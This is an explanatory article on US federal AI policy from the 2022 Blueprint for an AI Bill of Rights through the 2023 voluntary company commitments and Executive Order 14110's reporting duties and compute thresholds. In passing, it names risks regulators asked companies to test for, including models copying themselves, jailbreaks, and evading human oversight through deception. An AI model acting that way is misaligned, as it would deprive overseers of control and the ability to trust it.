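# The Biden administration's AI policy from the AI Bill of Rights to Executive Order 14110, 2022–2023

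## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022

US President Joe Biden's administration issued three main documents on artificial intelligence (AI) between October 2022 and October 2023. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that sets out five civil-rights principles, on 4 October 2022. On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies made pledges on safety, security and trust at the White House. These pledges are known as the voluntary commitments. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

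### What a White House can do without Congress

Congress passed no general AI law in this period, so the administration used its existing powers, which varied considerably in legal force.

A white paper has no legal force. Officials use it to state a view, and agencies and companies may follow or ignore its advice. A company's pledge is only slightly stronger. The company risks its reputation if it breaks the promise but owes the government nothing, although the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose public promises deceive its customers.

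An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which must carry it out. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), another White House office, often turns such an order into detailed binding instructions. A president can give orders to private companies only where the Constitution or an existing law grants that power. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it struck down Harry Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills. The next president can revoke an executive order with a signature.

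Agency rules bind companies directly. Where Congress has given an agency power to regulate, the agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The process is slow, and courts can strike down the rule, but a new president who wants to repeal a final rule generally has to send the agency through the same process.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the fact sheet released with the Blueprint, lists several of these tools. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed a rule that, once final, would prohibit health programs from discriminating through algorithms used in clinical decisions. The housing department promised guidance on how it interprets the existing Fair Housing Act as applied to tenant-screening software. The Consumer Financial Protection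 Bureau had confirmed that existing law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when a complex algorithm made the decision.

### From an op-ed to a white paper

On 8 October 2021, Eric Lander, Biden's science adviser and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Alondra Nelson, OSTP's deputy director for science and society, announced the project behind the Blueprint in *Wired*. In *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World*, Lander and Nelson (2021) argued that Americans had adopted the original Bill of Rights to guard against a powerful government and now needed one to guard against powerful technologies. The rights they suggested included knowing when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights and having recourse when an algorithm does harm.

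They also said the government could enforce such rights by refusing to buy software that violated them, requiring federal contractors to comply, or adopting new laws and regulations. Lander told a Stanford University conference later that year that the bill of rights would be the basis for regulation and legislation, TechTarget reported.

A year of consultation followed, with Nelson as its public face. According to the Blueprint's appendix, OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions on subjects from consumer rights to criminal justice, and met privately with companies and advocacy groups. Its request for information on biometrics (technologies that identify people or infer things about them from faces, voices or movements) drew 130 responses, including some from civil-rights groups, Microsoft, Palantir and the facial-recognition company Clearview AI. More than 300 people attended two public listening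 sessions.

Much of the work took place inside the government. At the launch, Alondra Nelson thanked more than 30 agencies, departments and components (Nelson, 2022, *Remarks of Dr. Alondra Nelson at the White House Gathering*). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who spent 15 months at OSTP and helped write the text, told Hendrix (2022, *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*) that it took time to make sure everyone in the government was comfortable with the wording. He said some colleagues had at first asked why the team was being so negative about technology.

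The administration presented the Blueprint as civil-rights policy. On 20 January 2021, his first day in office, Biden had signed Executive Order 13985, which told the federal government to advance racial equity and support underserved communities. OSTP cited that order in the Blueprint's foreword and described its principles as fully consistent with it. Susan Rice, Biden's domestic policy adviser, said in the White House fact sheet that the Blueprint and the agency actions delivered on the president's "day one promise" on equity. In the release post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) dedicated the document to people whom algorithms had already harmed: older Americans who lost health benefits, fathers whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition match, and Black patients whom software had kept from a kidney transplant.

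### The five principles

OSTP wrote the principles in the second person, describing what "you" should be able to expect. Most of the Blueprint is a technical companion, which lists real cases of harm for each principle, followed by the practices that developers and users of a system should adopt.

The Blueprint's first principle is that systems should be safe and effective. Hundreds of hospitals had installed a commercial model that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and that its false alarms made staff less attentive. To prevent such failures, OSTP called for testing before deployment, in conditions as close as possible to real use and with existing human performance as the minimum standard. It said developers should be willing not to deploy a system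 at all because of the test results.

The Blueprint calls for protection from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unjustified worse treatment by an automated system on grounds such as race, sex or disability. OSTP gave the example of a hiring tool that had learned from the records of a mostly male workforce and marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". In another example, a lender's automated system was much more likely to charge applicants higher prices for refinancing a student loan if they had attended a historically Black college, even after researchers controlled for other credit-related factors. A college can serve as a proxy for race, meaning data that correlates closely with race and so brings it into the decision without naming it. OSTP wanted developers to search for proxies, remove them where possible, measure differences in outcome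 between groups, and justify in writing any difference that remained.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights illustrates its data privacy principle with, among other examples, a local public housing authority that installed facial recognition at the entrances to its complexes to help the police. Video of residents and visitors went to the local police department for scanning. OSTP held that organizations should collect only data strictly needed for a specific purpose. It also opposed continuous surveillance in housing, schools and workplaces where the surveillance was likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.

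The Blueprint illustrates its principle of notice and explanation with a case from policing. A predictive system was meant to identify the people most likely to commit gun violence or fall victim to it, partly from their social ties to gang members. People ended up on a watch list with no explanation of how the system had chosen them. OSTP asked for plain-language notice that a system is in use, and for an explanation with the decision or soon after it. In high-stakes settings such as criminal justice, it wanted only models whose full workings people can examine in advance.

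The last principle, human alternatives, consideration and fallback, is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system where appropriate and reach a person who can fix a mistake. OSTP illustrated the need for this with the case of a patient who could not get pain medication because a hospital's software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system.

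### Which systems the principles cover

The Blueprint applies to automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to essential services such as health care and government benefits. OSTP defined an automated system as "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to make or aid decisions, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. This definition excludes little beyond background infrastructure such as web hosting, so whether the Blueprint covers a system depends almost entirely on the system's potential impact. The examples in the appendix include credit scores, tenant screening, license plate readers, ankle monitors, exam-cheating detectors, and electrical grid controls.

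This test depends on how a system is used and how it affects people, not on how capable the model is. In one of OSTP's cases, an older client with disabilities lost her Medicaid-funded home care because of a state eligibility algorithm, which would be in scope even if it were a page of simple arithmetic. A huge model that only sorted pictures of distant galaxies would be out of scope. OSTP said it chose this approach because definitions of AI keep changing and less sophisticated tools can do the same harm. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the team wanted something "proof against the way in which technology can change its name".

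The Blueprint's focus on how systems are used had a drawback that became easier to see after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, and a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used does not obviously fall under any of the Blueprint's headings. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, instead tied its reporting requirements to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

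### Legal status, and the looser terms for police

The Blueprint states on its second page that it "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy". It does not change any statute or regulation or give anyone a right they can enforce in court. Some of the protections it describes, such as the ban on employment discrimination, were already law, and OSTP acknowledged that others would need new laws or policies.

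Under the same disclaimer, government agencies remain free to do anything the law already allows, and this extends to policing, intelligence work and national security. OSTP accepted that police might have to withhold or adjust notice to protect sources and methods, and that they might protect civil rights through "alternate mechanisms". For defense and national security, it pointed to the ethics principles that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had written for themselves. These agencies remained subject to courts and existing policy, so the Blueprint did not release them from any obligation. But the allowance for police is in tension with OSTP's own example of the watch list, a police system it used to show why people need an explanation. Venkatasubramanian conceded to Hendrix that law enforcement was an area of well-known concerns and "very little governance", where the work was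 still in progress.

Any legal force would have to come from agencies using their own powers, which are uneven. In the same interview, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution said that the FTC can demand data from companies and check it for discrimination, while the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can pursue an employer that uses a biased hiring tool but not the vendor that built it. Venkatasubramanian replied that a Labor Department office could reach further by setting terms for federal contractors.

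### Reception

Civil-rights and privacy groups mostly welcomed the document. *What They Are Saying* (2022), a page the White House published two weeks later, includes endorsements from the heads of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT called the Blueprint an important step in recognizing how algorithmic systems can deepen inequality. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference saw "important principles that can help establish rules of the road".

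The page is less reliable as a record of what these groups wanted. Alan Butler of EPIC called the Blueprint a significant step. Butler also asked, in EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022), that the government's own systems meet its goals, but officials left that part out. They also quoted ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union without the main objection in the ACLU statement, that "there should be no loopholes or carve-outs for these protections". Moore argued that automated systems do some of their best-documented and most severe harm in policing and national security, where a person's liberty is at stake. The White House also quoted the digital-rights group Access Now, but used only the first half of its sentence, about a "monumental impact" on civil liberties, and dropped the second half, about missing safeguards.

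Other critics thought the document too weak. Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) relayed the journalist Khari Johnson's complaint that it "has no power over the large tech companies". Engler sympathized somewhat with people tired of AI ethics principles but thought this set worth having. He reasoned that the Trump administration had issued two significant executive orders on AI, neither of which put civil liberties at the center, and that a White House statement carries more weight than the many other statements of AI principles.

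The software trade groups BSA and SIIA publicly praised the Blueprint. The HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), written for large employers, highlighted the disclaimer under the words "Treading (very) lightly" and described the "blueprint" label as a step back from the original plan. The association was right about the step back, because the text included neither the procurement ban nor the contractor requirement that Lander and Nelson had floated in 2021, though the accompanying fact sheet promised new guidance on how the government buys AI.

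### Did federal departments follow it?

In *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) examined whether officials had acted on the white paper by its first anniversary. They searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for mentions of the Blueprint by name and for work after October 2022 that fitted at least one of its principles.

Five departments had mentioned the Blueprint: Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs. Twelve of the fifteen departments, including those five, had done work in line with at least one of its principles. (That leaves three exceptions, but the paper's footnote lists only two, Interior and Transportation.) The researchers could not show that the Blueprint had caused any of this work, and they often found a likelier cause. Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI in December 2022, but did so under a 2020 Trump order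 on trustworthy AI. Health and Human Services had published its AI strategy in January 2021, before the Blueprint came out. Public concern after ChatGPT's release was another possible explanation. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on the departments was "limited to non-existent".

This finding is convincing about what public documents show but weaker about influence, for reasons the researchers acknowledged. Officials can take up advice from a White House office without citing it, so a search of public documents will miss those cases, though interviews might reveal them. The study also left out independent agencies, and three of these, the FTC, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, account for several of the more forceful items in the White House fact sheet.

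Earlier work is also difficult to treat as evidence against the Blueprint. Dozens of agencies had spent the previous year helping to prepare it, so something a department did in mid-2022 may have come out of the same discussions. Equally, OSTP may have collected what agencies were already doing and given it a new name. Public records are not enough to determine which happened.

The study also did not cover states or companies. Data & Society (2023), a research institute whose director had endorsed the Blueprint, kept a list of actions it credited to the Blueprint. In September 2023 it added a California executive order that told state agencies to write generative AI guidelines that build on the Blueprint, and a Veterans Affairs framework that incorporated the Blueprint's principles. By then civil-society groups were also campaigning to make those principles binding on the federal government.

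## The voluntary commitments from AI companies, July 2023

The Blueprint described what people should be able to expect when a lender, hospital or police force used an automated system on them. In the spring of 2023, the White House began asking the few companies that built the most capable general-purpose models for promises about the models themselves.

### Why officials turned to the model builders

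In March 2023, less than four months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. That month Arati Prabhakar, OSTP's new director, took a laptop into the Oval Office to give Biden a demonstration (Levy, 2024). Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, later told an interviewer that Biden "was as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Fortune, 2023).

A new law looked unlikely. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have limited the data companies could collect and barred discriminatory uses of it, cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. But neither chamber voted on it before that Congress ended in January 2023.

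In *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (Klein, 2025), Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023, explained why the companies mattered so much. He said the Defense Department had paid for most of the revolutionary technologies of the previous century, including nuclear weapons, the early internet and GPS, which gave the government an understanding of each technology and some power to steer it. Private companies had built modern AI without such funding, so the government did not have that understanding or power by default.

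Buchanan was defending his record by then, but he had given much the same explanation while in office, to Haddad (2024), host of the Washington AI Network podcast. That explanation accounts better for which companies were chosen than for why the administration chose pledges over rules. His remarks to Haddad about legal limits are more useful on the second point. He said the executive branch had no authority to make companies watermark their output or publish details of their training data.

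### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris led a White House meeting on 4 May with the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The evening before, a senior official speaking on condition of anonymity explained the administration's reasoning on a White House press call.

The official said that companies had a "fundamental responsibility" to make sure, before release, that their products were safe and secure and protected people's rights. One reporter asked whether the administration trusted them to do this, given the history of social media. Without saying yes, the official replied that everyone would need to behave responsibly with the new technology and that the meeting would cover how the companies planned to keep the promises they had already made.

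The official also argued that dealing with the harms of existing systems would provide "the basis for effective responses" to the much more powerful systems likely to follow. On this view, the administration did not have to choose between addressing current discrimination and preparing for future dangers.

The official called the Blueprint "an important anchor and a roadmap" and announced that major AI companies would let thousands of people test their models that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The testers were to judge the models against the Blueprint and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Asked which risks worried the administration, the official listed safety and security, civil rights, privacy, trust in democracy, and jobs. The security examples were self-driving cars and cyberattacks. Nobody on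 the 23-minute call mentioned biological weapons or models that copy themselves, though both appear in the text that companies accepted in July.

Buchanan told Haddad that officials used the May meeting to raise the need for voluntary commitments and then worked on them with the companies. Seven companies announced the commitments eleven weeks after the meeting: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

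### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text of the eight commitments, under the headings of safety, security and trust. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, the promises about testing, security and reporting covered no product available on the day of the announcement, and a company that always trailed the leader might never release a model they covered.

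The text provides for no inspector or auditor to check compliance. Outsiders had to rely on whatever each promise would bring into public view.

| Commitment | What a company promised | Models covered | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety:** 1. Red-teaming | To have staff and independent experts probe models for listed dangers | Major public releases in scope | The company's own account of its procedures |
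| 2. Information sharing | To join a forum for shared safety standards | No particular models | Membership, but not what members tell each other |
| **Security:** 3. Protecting model weights | To restrict access, watch for insider theft and store weights securely | Unreleased models in scope | Only what the company chose to disclose |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | To reward people who find and report weaknesses | Systems in scope | The published terms of the reward program |
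| **Trust:** 5. Marking AI content | To watermark audio and images or record their origin, and offer a tool that recognizes them | Public systems in scope, once the marking method exists | The tool itself |
| 6. Public reporting | To publish capabilities, limits, suitable uses and test results | Significant public releases in scope | The reports |
| 7. Research on societal risks | To support safety teams and research, advance privacy and protect children | No particular models | Published research, with no measure of success |
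| 8. Society's greatest challenges | To support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help train workers | Frontier systems in general | Announced projects, with no measure of success |

The third commitment covers model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who steals them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

Officials described some of these promises more generously than the wording supports. In the fact sheet for the July event, archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they said users would know when content was AI-generated. But the commitment itself omits text, which was ChatGPT's main product. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it therefore did not address AI-written disinformation campaigns. They acknowledged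 that watermarking text is technically hard, but could not tell whether that was why text was omitted.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. Few of the September group competed at the frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version they signed, covers any model more powerful than the best one the signing company had already made, so it also applies to new models from companies behind the leader. But unlike the July text, it commits companies to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" and in ways consistent with their contracts.

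### How much room bias and privacy get

The red-teaming commitment lists five matters that deserve "significant attention": biological, chemical and radiological risks; cyber capabilities; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its capacity to copy itself; and societal risks "such as bias and discrimination". The July text names specific dangers for the biological and cyber items, such as lowering the barriers to making a weapon or helping someone exploit a software flaw, but does not specify what testers should look for when testing for bias.

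Bias comes up again in the sixth commitment, under which the public reports must discuss a model's effects on fairness. The seventh is the only commitment specifically about bias and privacy, and it is two sentences long. In the first sentence, companies "recognize the importance" of avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. The actual promises are in the second, where companies commit "generally" to several things, including advancing privacy and protecting children, but not to avoiding bias. The fact sheet's version is again stronger, with the companies promising to roll out AI that mitigates these dangers.

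Privacy gets even less space. The commitments do not list it among the things companies are to test for or report on. The main addition on privacy in the September version limits the companies' duties by requiring red-teaming and information sharing to respect privacy law.

The companies did address discrimination, but their promises about it were vaguer. They also promised nothing to people affected by automated decisions, such as the explanation or human review that the Blueprint calls for, partly because a model's developer often does not know who will use it to screen tenants or job applicants. Ee and O'Brien interpret the emphasis on safety and security as giving priority to national security, whereas documents such as NIST's framework often present it alongside privacy and fairness.

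### Objections, and the officials' answer

Critics mainly complained that the pledges were vague and unenforceable, and that the leading companies already did much of what they promised. The text is indeed vague. As Ee and O'Brien noted, the commitments do not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore red-team a model, find something alarming and release it anyway without breaking its word. The commitments also do not specify when a company may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with some of its most advanced models. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in CNAS (2023) that there should probably be limits on how widely a developer can distribute a model that could threaten national security.

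Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear how much force the pledges would have without legislation, and whether they would help or hinder regulation. Buchanan told Haddad in an interview that the companies had made their promises to the public as well as to the president, so "everyone can hold the companies accountable". The public can do that only where it can see what a company does, and Buchanan conceded in the same interview that the government could not compel companies to publish information about their training data.

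The third complaint is partly right. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and had published a report on the model's risks and limitations. The DEF CON test was also agreed in May, before the July text existed. But the pledges added a common list of commitments, and companies that had done less could now publicly fall short of it.

In its July text, the White House called the pledges "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in its fact sheet for the September signing it described them as a "bridge to government action". Both times it said an executive order was on the way. In an August interview with the Associated Press, published by Fortune as *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks…* (2023), Prabhakar said that the realities of the market limit how far a company can go, even with the best intentions.

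The administration issued the order it had promised, which turned part of the testing pledge into a duty to report results. Buchanan told Klein that the companies "never knew that was coming" and that some were unhappy about it. He offered this as evidence against the charge that the companies had shaped the rules to suit themselves. It is reasonable evidence about the reporting duty but weaker evidence about the pledges, which officials had worked out with the companies.

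### How the companies kept their word

A year after the announcement, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people for reporting flaws, but not for reporting jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the pledge specifically mentions. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

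Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) published the most thorough check of whether companies kept the commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that follow the original wording, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

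The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only months before the cutoff, came last with 13 percent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September signatories 45 percent.

Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights, with an average of 17 percent and eleven companies scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every listed risk, and only those two had a suitable arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers observed is also good marketing. The highest average, 92 percent for marking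 AI content, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The researchers acknowledged that a company might protect its weights well and have good security reasons for not disclosing how. A positive score can also mislead. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Because the study has no scores from before July 2023, it cannot show that the pledges changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories scored higher because their business practices already matched the commitments more closely, which fits the complaint about existing practice.

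The study also shows how little the companies had promised on discrimination. Its four indicators for the seventh commitment, on societal risks, cover safety teams, safety research, privacy and children. None measures whether a company made its models less biased, because the researchers took the indicators from a sentence that contains no such promise.

Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not cancel the pledges, which the companies had made in their own names. The pledges were to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify who decides when that has happened. By March 2025, Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded that the company still intended to honor them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly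 Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

Trump returned to voluntary pledges on 29 September 2026, when he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Like the 2023 commitments, the accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala noted in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

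## Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duties for developers of the largest models

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first seven companies made their pledges. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register and consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Its duties for developers of the largest models are in Section 4.2.

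### Eight principles and a long list of tasks

The order begins with eight principles for federal AI policy. AI should be safe and secure, and the government should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, and protect consumers, privacy and civil liberties. The government should also manage the risks of its own AI use and lead internationally. These principles were to guide agencies and created no duties for companies.

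The order assigns most of its tasks to a named official and sets a deadline. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Department of Energy had the same period to plan tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Treasury had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI-related cybersecurity risks.

Biden could not give such tasks to independent regulators such as the FTC. The order's definition of an agency excludes them, and he only "encouraged" them to act.

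### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose reporting duties on companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to do so. The order used this term for large general-purpose models with dangerous abilities. The duties also applied to anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster, a set of connected machines powerful enough to train such a model. Companies then had to keep the government informed "on an ongoing basis".

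A model developer had to report its current and planned training work, including how it protected a training run from sophisticated attackers. Because the duty covered planned training, the government could learn about a model before it existed. The developer also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it kept them secure. In the July pledges, companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to tell the government how they did it.

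Once NIST had written guidelines for red-teaming, developers also had to report how their models performed in tests based on those guidelines and what they had done to make the models safer. Until then, they had to report the results of any red-team tests they had run on whether a model could find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, replicate itself, or help non-state actors obtain biological weapons.

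All four resemble items in the July pledges. The pledges also listed societal risks such as bias and discrimination, which the interim duty omits. NIST could have added these through its guidelines, because the order's general definition of red-teaming mentions discriminatory outputs.

Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He relied on a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for these regulations.

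### No required tests and no veto

Section 4.2 does not order companies to test their models. The interim duty covers "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on the four dangers, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, nevertheless described the section as imposing "AI model testing and reporting requirements".

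The order also created no license, waiting period or power to stop a release. A company could discover that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, report this to Commerce and release the model the next day without breaching section 4.2. Unlike the July pledges, the order meant that officials would know about the finding, but the public might not, because Commerce treated the reports as confidential.

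### A definition based on danger, a trigger based on compute

The order defines a dual-use foundation model largely by what it can do. To qualify, a model must be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data from other parts without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

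The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards to stop users from exploiting these abilities.

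This definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until its developer has trained and tested it. The order therefore required the Commerce Department to set measurable technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The duties also applied to computing clusters whose machines were in one data center, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

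The definition and the interim trigger could cover different models, since a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations might have every ability that worried officials and a harmless one might exceed that number. The mismatch is clearest for biological models. A model trained mainly on DNA has hardly learned from "broad data", and it could pass the lower threshold of 10²³ operations with far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. That threshold was a sensible precaution against biological weapons, but it does not follow from the definition.

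### Working out whether a model crosses the line

Developers can estimate training compute before they start, using a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word, part of a word, or a similarly small unit of other data. For each training token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

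| Training data | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Above the interim line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| General | 1.1 trillion | 15 trillion | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | No, but only just |
| General | 2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Mainly DNA | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes, because the line is 10²³ |

Whether a model crosses the reporting threshold also depends on what counts as one operation. Commerce's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) counts a multiplication combined with an addition as two operations. Counting the pair as one would halve the total for the 2-trillion-parameter model to 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold.

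A cluster at the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, running at full theoretical speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower. At 40 percent of theoretical speed, the same work would take about 29 days. A cluster half the size could do it in twice the time, and the developer would still have to report the model even though the cluster's owner would not have to report the cluster.

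### Capable models below the threshold

The order's initial reporting threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models. In September 2024, almost a year after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

By 2026, some of the most capable models fell below the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used less than this amount, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum.

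If the interim trigger had still applied, Anthropic would not have had to report those models based on their training compute alone. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute.

Such a trigger would still have some use despite the disclosure, because "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, thought the largest Claude models might well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty to report computing clusters would also have applied to anyone who owned a large enough cluster, whatever they trained on it.

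Commerce could have lowered the reporting threshold, which would have required more companies to report. In late 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks estimated leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's disclosure shows that this figure is a poor estimate for most Claude models.

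### Why Biden used the Defense Production Act

Biden needed an existing law to bind private companies, and he chose the Defense Production Act, enacted in 1950 during the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to put defense orders ahead of other customers' or to expand production. Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to direct General Motors and other companies to make ventilators.

Section 4.2 relied on a less familiar provision of the Defense Production Act that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the law. The provision specifically covers information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

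In the Federal Register notice of its 2024 proposal, Commerce argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and intelligence equipment already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies were building such models and how reliable they were, since an accident in military use could kill people. The government also needed to know whether attackers could disable or manipulate the models, and whether hostile states or groups could use them to develop weapons.

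### The charge of overreach

Mehra conceded that Biden "plausibly derived" his authority from the act's information clause. But Mehra read the clause as covering only information that serves the act's main purpose, which is to keep goods and services critical to national defense available. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra argued that the reports seemed more useful for writing future AI regulations than for producing or protecting anything.

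Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which they hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in a statute that does not clearly grant it. Mehra acknowledged that courts had traditionally used the doctrine against agency regulations, but thought they might extend it to an executive order that directs agencies to act.

Part of this objection rests on mistaking the order's general aims for those of section 4.2. Mehra wrote that the reporting duties were meant to help label AI content and reduce harms such as fraud, discrimination and worker displacement. Those phrases come from the order's opening sections, which introduce the whole document. Section 4.2 states a narrower purpose, the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Its list of required information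 does not mention bias or jobs. The act's clause on industry studies also does not mention shortages.

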